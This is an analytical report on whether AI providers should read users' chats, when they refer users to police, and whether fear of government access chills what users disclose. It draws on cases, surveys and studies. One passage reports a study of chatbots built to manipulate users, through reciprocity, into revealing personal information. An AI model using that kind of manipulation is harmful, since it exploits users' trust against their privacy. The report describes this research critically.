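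A warrant canary is a statement that a company has received no secret orders, which it removes if it receives one. The legal theory in the United States is that the government can forbid a company to speak but can't easily make it lie, though courts haven't really tested this. In Britain, removing the statement could itself unlawfully disclose that a notice exists. Canaries are also of little use for intelligence demands once a company reports those demands in ranges that start at zero, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, because the published range can be the same before and after the first order.

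## What is lost when the provider cannot read conversations?

A provider that can't read conversations loses most of its ability to notice people who use its models to hurt others. It can still train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't find users who get around the refusals, ban them or warn anyone. How much this matters depends on the kind of misuse.

### What providers look for

**Child sexual abuse material** leads to far more reports than anything else. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A program can do this without anyone reading the chat.

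**Fraud** is harder to recognise. In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts whose owners had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). A single request to polish a lawyer's letter looks harmless, and the fraud may become obvious only after dozens of such requests.

**Cyberattacks** raise the same problem, which is why Anthropic keeps 30 days of prompts for its strongest models. The possible damage is also growing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

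**Misbehaving agents** give providers a reason to keep logs even when every user is honest. An agent can misread an instruction and damage a system while its user is away. The agent's log may be the only record of what went wrong, and the provider needs it to fix the model.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 bans, and the company reversed 42,000 of those, or about 11%. Bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the total is a poor measure of how many users were dangerous.

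### Two warnings

Planned violence is the hardest case, because angry people and novelists write many of the same things as attackers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company tries to tell them apart. Automated systems flag a chat, and trained staff read it along with the surrounding conversation. OpenAI investigates the most serious cases further and contacts the police if staff find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

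In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to alert Canadian police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted by the law firm Edelson in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that staff hadn't seen "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after she had killed eight people, six of them children, and her name had become public.

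In the Florida case, by contrast, Anthropic reported a user's messages to law enforcement. Early on 26 September 2026, a woman told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. About 20 hours later, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and its reviewers read them before the company made the report. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that she faces a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff told a local television station that she later said she used AI like a "diary" (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*).

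OpenAI missed a warning, and Anthropic may have raised a false alarm. The news reports don't establish whether the woman had a gun or meant to use it. Either way, she faces prison over words she apparently thought were private.

The charge is unusual. *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) quotes the Florida law as covering threats sent in any way that lets them "be viewed by another person". A message to a machine doesn't obviously qualify, but Anthropic's staff can read flagged chats, so prosecutors could argue that they are the other person. The same words in a paper diary would probably not be a crime.

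If both users had chosen a service that the provider couldn't read, the Florida deputies would probably never have heard about the threats. The Canadian police would still have heard nothing from OpenAI before the shooting. Tumbler Ridge is therefore better evidence that OpenAI set its threshold for referring accounts to police too high than that reading chats prevents attacks. But OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today, which it couldn't do if it were unable to read the chats.

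### How many false alarms?

When attackers are rare, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and a classifier flags all of them along with one in 10,000 of the others. Reviewers then receive 80 real warnings and about 80,000 false ones. If they refer 1% of the false ones to the police, the police hear about 800 harmless people, ten for every attacker.

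These numbers are invented. OpenAI's real filter must be much stricter, since the company made only a little over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. A stricter filter usually misses more real threats. The reviewers may also be overstretched. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content.

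A referral can be based on false statements even when the danger is real. The Florida man who described plans to kill his ex-girlfriend told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He was harassing her, however, and received eight years' probation.

When OpenAI reported a Florida man who had described a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, the police got only his side of the conversation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). A Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that another OpenAI referral also left out ChatGPT's replies. The farmer, who is accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, denies guilt. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet, Rijo reports. Leaving out ChatGPT's replies limits how much OpenAI discloses,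 but it can also hide whether the user was writing fiction or whether the chatbot encouraged him.

### What the companies tell users

No major US AI company explains exactly what would make it report a user. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and proposes eight criteria for proactive referral, based partly on the rules that let therapists break confidentiality. A "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance.

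| Criterion | Status | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| Judgment based on facts, with human review and published deciding factors | Required | Only OpenAI says that people decide; no company publishes the deciding facts |
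| Suitable recipient, so police don't receive self-harm cases | Recommended | Only OpenAI makes this distinction |
| Minimum necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| Separate control over using the chat to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice before and after | Advance notice required; later notice recommended | Only OpenAI describes its procedure; no company says it tells users afterwards |

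OpenAI does best, partly because the researchers let its narrow safety notice override its privacy policy, which also allows sharing with governments to protect rights and property. If the privacy policy takes precedence instead, OpenAI's referrals are not limited to serious or imminent harm. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property as well as people.

The study covers published wording, not what companies do. Its three evaluators, all of them authors, agreed on 41 of 48 judgments, so some of the wording was hard to classify even with shared guidelines.

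On the reported facts, the Florida referral would probably pass the test, because the woman named a target, said she would attack immediately and later mentioned a gun. Cheon and colleagues would still want a judge to review separately whether prosecutors could punish her for the conversation itself. That seems sensible, since grounds for urgently checking on someone may not be enough to imprison her.

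The Tumbler Ridge case is harder to judge without the full chats. Cheon and colleagues allow an exception to the imminence requirement when a user describes concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, and a reviewer confirms that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of doing so. Violent scenarios alone wouldn't meet that standard.

Companies could object that published criteria teach attackers what not to type. The researchers ask companies to publish which kinds of facts are decisive, such as target, means and timing, but not how they detect them. An attacker could still learn to leave those facts out, but most people can already guess that naming a victim and a date is alarming.

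### When must a company report?

US law mostly lets companies decide whether to look for harmful use and report it. The Stored Communications Act's exception for life-threatening emergencies allows a company to report a user but doesn't require it to. The duty to report child sexual abuse material doesn't require companies to search for it, so a provider that can't read its users' files can comply without reporting anything.

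The Tumbler Ridge negligence lawsuits could change companies' incentives even if no legislature acts. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a California court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Cheon and colleagues describe legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal to apply a narrow version of this duty to AI companies. If courts accepted it, a company could be liable for ignoring a warning its staff had read, so companies might face less legal risk if they didn't review conversations.

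The EU goes further by requiring a hosting service, under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, to tell the authorities promptly when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. It is unclear how far Article 18 covers private chats. Anthropic, for example, says that only certain features of Claude.ai fall within the Act.

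In Canada, OpenAI promised ministers that it would set up a direct contact with police and keep working on its criteria. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that regulation should start with transparency. He would require companies to publish their referral standards and annual totals, and have the government develop uniform requirements if those standards prove unsatisfactory. This would help outsiders judge the false-alarm problem without forcing companies to send every doubtful chat to police. In the United States, several states have subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026), but an investigation doesn't create a duty to report.

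### From voluntary monitoring to state access

A government can also obtain monitoring by bargaining with the provider. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report any malicious activity to the government. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments.

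This agreement could make it hard for Anthropic to give up its logs, because a company that stopped reading prompts would struggle to report malicious activity. The agreement didn't create the logs, since Anthropic's retention rule for its strongest models began on 9 June.

The reported terms don't specify whether Anthropic must supply names and chats or only technical descriptions of attacks. If the Stored Communications Act covers Claude, Anthropic could hand over chats only under one of the Act's exceptions. Many cyberattacks endanger nobody's life, so the emergency exception often wouldn't apply. Another exception covers evidence of crime that a provider finds inadvertently, but a company that deliberately scans for misuse would have trouble relying on it. The agreement could also help a defendant argue that Anthropic was searching on the government's behalf, which would make the search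 subject to the Fourth Amendment.

### Can a provider check chats without reading them?

Classifiers inside protected hardware could examine a chat without showing it to the provider, and could make the model refuse, end the conversation or block a known abuse image. They work less well when someone has to judge context, because a human reviewer can't read the chat unless the system releases it. In a design like Meta's, the company also doesn't know whose chat it is, so it can't easily ban the user, call the police or connect hundreds of small prompts from one attacker.

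The designers could let the classifier release serious cases with the user's identity. That would preserve some referrals, but it would also create a way to extract private chats. A government could then order the company to add a topic to the classifier's list.

**On-device checks** have a similar weakness. The phone scans text or images before encrypting them, so the provider doesn't need to see harmless content. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2021 warning from 14 security researchers that such scanning creates serious security and privacy risks. A determined offender can also use a modified app. Hash matching suits this approach best because it compares files with a fixed list, though users would still have to trust whoever controls the list.

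Keeping only flagged chats would protect most users from later warrants while still giving reviewers some conversations to read. Suppose a classifier flags one chat in 1,000 and the provider erases the rest immediately. Someone who has ten chats a day would have about seven on file after two years, instead of 7,300. Those seven could be the most damaging ones, and they would include any false alarms. The provider would also miss dangers that build up gradually. OpenAI says some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several.

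A company could restrict access to dangerous capabilities more tightly, monitoring its most powerful cybersecurity tools closely and offering more privacy for everything else. Providers have already tried limiting access. In June, US authorities let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Limiting access makes good sense for hacking, where a stronger model can do much more damage, but it does little about someone planning a shooting, who doesn't need an advanced model.

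### Is the loss worth accepting?

The best argument for letting providers read chats is that they may be the only ones who see a warning. A friend can report a threat made in a text message, but nobody else is present when someone confides a plan to a chatbot. The provider also supplies the model that might help with the plan, so it has more responsibility than a telephone company. Preventing even a few killings could justify reading a small number of flagged chats.

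The best argument against letting providers read conversations is that they must search everyone's to find the few worth referring to police, and the resulting logs are available for any purpose the law allows. The benefits are also hard to measure. Rijo notes that OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, but the company hasn't published how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI's first community safety report is due in early 2027, and it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country.

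The case for monitoring is stronger for cyberattacks than for ordinary conversations, because attackers need capable models and can often be identified only from many prompts. Hash matching can detect many abuse images without human readers. Violence is the hardest case, because a useful judgment usually requires a person to read the conversations that users most want to keep private.

Careful attackers can avoid monitoring by running a model on their own computers, which weakens the case for searching everyone else's chats. But some dangerous people are not careful. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her.

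## Does fear of government access change what users say?

Fear of government access changes what some people say, especially those who fear prosecution over what they ask. But no published experiment appears to have tested the effect of government access on its own, so nobody knows how common this is. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* says that users censor themselves when they are unsure whether chats are confidential. That is probably true of some users, but there is little evidence for it.

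### Trust and trustworthiness

Users can trust a service that isn't trustworthy, or not trust one that is, because trust is what they believe about the service, while trustworthiness depends on its design, its contracts and the law.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chat with either ordinary chatbots or ones designed to extract personal information. The malicious chatbots extracted significantly more of it. The most effective ones used reciprocity, the habit of giving something back to someone who has been generous. Users mistakenly trusted these chatbots, rating their privacy risk as low.

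Users who doubt that deletion works may hold back questions that would have left no lasting record. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen believed that the company would probably keep copies of chats they deleted. They were partly right, because deletion has exceptions, but most deleted chats are gone after about a month.

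What users say depends on how much they trust a company, whether or not it has earned that trust by limiting what police can get. A company could therefore make users more open through advertising alone, without reducing the data it can hand over.

### What do users know?

Many Americans don't know that authorities can demand their chats. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, a survey of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI conversations, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats. Yet 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and offers a competing chat service, and it didn't weight the results.

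KEYT's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution* reports a law firm's survey of 1,000 people in which half were unaware that courts can subpoena chats, though law firms benefit from publicity about this risk. The two surveys differ too much to give a reliable figure, but both suggest that many people are unaware of the risk.

Reading the privacy policy might not help much. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that the policies of six US developers often left out essential information. OpenAI's rules on chat data were spread over at least six documents.

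Some users also believe they have protections that don't exist. Kaleva and colleagues describe an earlier study of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Many of them assumed that US medical privacy law covered their conversations.

### Does it matter that the recipient is the government?

The best experiment on who receives chats found that the recipient made almost no difference to how users judged the sharing. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 300 US ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared their conversations with a third party. They randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them.

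| Change in the scenario | Change in appropriateness rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A government agency receives the chats instead of a hospital | −0.2 (not statistically significant) |
| The purpose is fighting terrorism instead of improving the user's experience | −1.4 (not statistically significant) |
| The chats are not anonymised | −1.4 |
| Personal details are left in | −2.0 |
| The user isn't told about the collection, instead of being asked first | −4.2 |

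Participants disliked nearly all the sharing, rating its appropriateness at 38 on average. Given the margin of error, the true difference in ratings between a hospital and a government agency is unlikely to be more than about two and a half points.

Users may still care about government access despite this result. Even secret collection lowered the ratings by only about four points, so participants may have been reacting to the general idea of sharing and paying little attention to details. "A government agency" is also vague, and people do seem to care which agency is asking when the question names one. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June poll of 1,003 US citizens, found that 16% thought technology companies should never give customers' data to the FBI on request, while 31% thought the same for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

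Tran and colleagues also measured what people find acceptable, which may differ from what they do. Their participants tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, but 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 13% had asked it for legal guidance.

### People who hold back

Kaleva and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that fear of the state changes what people ask chatbots. They interviewed 18 people, half of whom lived in states that ban abortion. Of those nine, six said they avoided asking chatbots about abortion because of the legal risk, and two had asked or would. Of the nine in states where abortion is legal, five had asked or would. The other four wouldn't, either because they preferred other sources or because they feared legal consequences even there.

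Some of these fears go well beyond what is known to happen. One woman in Tennessee said people in such states should assume their data is "going straight to the authorities", but OpenAI discloses content from very few accounts. Even a small chance of prosecution can be a good reason not to ask a chatbot, particularly when a search engine or a clinic abroad could answer the same question.

More often, people kept using the chatbot but told it less. Fifteen of the 18 left out details such as their name, age or symptoms. One gave only general information and accepted that she got general answers as a result. Another wanted to ask about miscarriage but didn't. University students interviewed for *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) also often adjusted what they disclosed because of their concerns instead of giving up AI.

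Eighteen interviews can't show how common this behaviour is, and some participants described what they would do rather than what they had done. Everyone in the study already used chatbots for reproductive health, so it also missed anyone too worried to start.

*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 60 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others, found similar fears. One man wouldn't tell a chatbot about his gender or sexual orientation because he feared that the government might be tracking transgender people. He wrote that he tries "not to leave a record". But he also valued the privacy of talking to a chatbot and felt he had nobody else to turn to. Another respondent had used AI to ask about sexual orientation while still in the closet. Closeted people may see a family member as a more immediate danger than the police.

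LGBTQ+ respondents were also about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, though the comparison group was very small. Their reasons for not using one included chatbots' flattery and AI's effect on their own thinking, so concern about surveillance can't explain the whole gap.

### The missing experiment

Two other experiments come close, but neither isolates the effect of knowing that police can get the conversation. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot’s Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, varied how a chatbot described its relationship with users, including whether it was ephemeral. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested privacy controls on 188 people who talked to an interview chatbot.

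A better test would randomly assign users to see a notice that police can obtain their chats with a warrant, a notice that company staff may read them, or no notice. Researchers could then compare how much each group disclosed about topics such as drug use or immigration status. The staff notice matters because any privacy warning might make people more careful. In a small study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that using a privacy panel, which wasn't about the police, had made them think more about privacy or become more cautious.

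### What happened after Snowden

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes behaviour comes from studies of online activity around June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's NSA leaks. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied Wikipedia traffic, and Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker studied Google searches.

| | Penney | Marthews and Tucker |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Monthly views of 48 English-language articles on terrorism-related topics, January 2012 to August 2014 | Google's index of search popularity for 282 terms in 11 countries |
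| Comparison | Before and after June 2013, and with less sensitive articles | Terms that raters thought could cause trouble with the US government, and less sensitive terms |
| Result | An immediate drop of roughly 20–30%, depending on the measure, and a lasting decline | A drop of about 2% for the riskiest terms, in an early version of the study |
| Main weaknesses | Few articles; the data left out mobile views; other news affects traffic | The index shows relative popularity, not the number of searches; people may have switched search engines |

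The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leaks, is a particular problem for Penney's study. It probably increased interest in terrorism, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Neither study had data on individual people or their reasons for no longer reading or searching. Still, two different sources of data show a decline in reading or searching about sensitive topics, which makes some chilling effect likely, though its size is much less certain.

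The effect could be larger for chatbots than for Wikipedia. A chat reveals more than a page view does and is usually linked to an account, while most Wikipedia readers aren't logged in. The effect could also be smaller, because Snowden exposed secret mass surveillance, while publicity about chatbots has mostly concerned individual suspects and the *New York Times* lawsuit and may frighten fewer people.

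A chilling effect would also be harder to detect in chatbot traffic than in Wikipedia traffic. A reader either opens an article or doesn't, but a chatbot user can ask on behalf of "a friend" or leave out the state she lives in. The number of chats would stay the same while the answers became less useful.

### Why does use keep growing?

About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew changed the question between the two surveys, so the exact increase is uncertain. During that time, a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, and the first warrant for ChatGPT data became public. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also found that reported use kept rising, even as trust in the AI industry softened after October 2025.

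This growth makes it unlikely that fear is driving people away from chatbots in large numbers. It says little about whether they hold things back. There are at least four explanations for why people keep using them:

- **Ignorance:** they don't know that the state can demand their chats. This is true of many people, but better information might not change much. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in messaging groups, in which even users who knew a lot about the bots' access typically kept using them because they were useful.
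- **Resignation:** they think the government can see everything anyway. In the YouGov poll, 25% believed that it was monitoring their own emails. Someone who believes that may see little extra harm in a chat log.
- **Low perceived risk:** they don't expect anyone to care about their questions. For most people this is a reasonable judgement.
- **Lack of alternatives:** they can't afford a professional or have nobody to ask. Several of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents used AI for this reason, including one who would rather have had a therapist "in all cases".

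Low perceived risk is probably the main reason users speak freely to chatbots despite possible government access. Fifteen of Kaleva and colleagues' 18 interviewees felt comfortable or neutral about asking chatbots about reproductive health in general, but 12 of them often felt differently about abortion. They seem to have judged the risk of each question separately, since people who were unaware of government access or resigned to it would have had little reason to treat one topic differently.

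### Do users switch to more private services?

Fear of government access does change what some users say. Several people interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health, chose Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections Anthropic stated at the time. Those protections can change, as they did when Anthropic began keeping consumers' data for longer.

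Downloads of Claude reportedly rose in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to give the US Defense Department unrestricted access to its technology for military and surveillance use. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In a March poll of 1,251 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 66% said the government shouldn't be able to force AI companies to grant unrestricted access for analysing Americans' personal data.

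The Claude downloads are weak evidence that users fear government access to their own chats. The dispute was about what the government could do with Anthropic's models, and new users may have been curious, opposed to the administration or responding to the publicity. A download also doesn't show what someone later told Claude, and a US warrant could still reach the chats of users who switched.

### Who bears the cost?

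Fear of government access mostly harms people who have a legal reason to worry and few other places to ask. If a patient leaves out a symptom, they may get worse advice, but including it may create evidence. People who can pay for a doctor or lawyer can avoid much of this problem, but Hobbs and colleagues' respondents often couldn't pay for one.

The evidence about migrants is indirect. In the YouGov poll, 31% of Hispanic respondents had at some point held back a post or message because they feared government monitoring, compared with 25% of all respondents. Only 147 Hispanic people answered, so the difference could be due to chance. The question also wasn't about chatbots or immigration status. But the strong opposition to sharing data with ICE makes it plausible that an undocumented worker would hesitate to ask a chatbot about a deportation notice.

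**Dissidents and journalists** are even harder to study, because the most cautious are unlikely to answer a survey about what they hide. The Chinese student in Berlin could write her speech without DeepSeek, and a reporter can keep a leaked file on her laptop rather than upload it, though both would lose some convenience or quality. Sources and first-time protesters may lose more, because they have less experience protecting themselves.

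Fear can also depend on who is in power. In the same poll, 35% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 had held something back, compared with 20% of Donald Trump's voters. Under a different president, the gap might narrow or reverse. Chatbot users also have to guess who will be able to demand their records in a few years.

People in legal trouble may face the worst choice, since useful advice often depends on the facts that could hurt them most. After *Heppner*, defendants who tell a chatbot those facts can't count on privilege. If they leave the facts out, they may get confident advice that doesn't fit their case.
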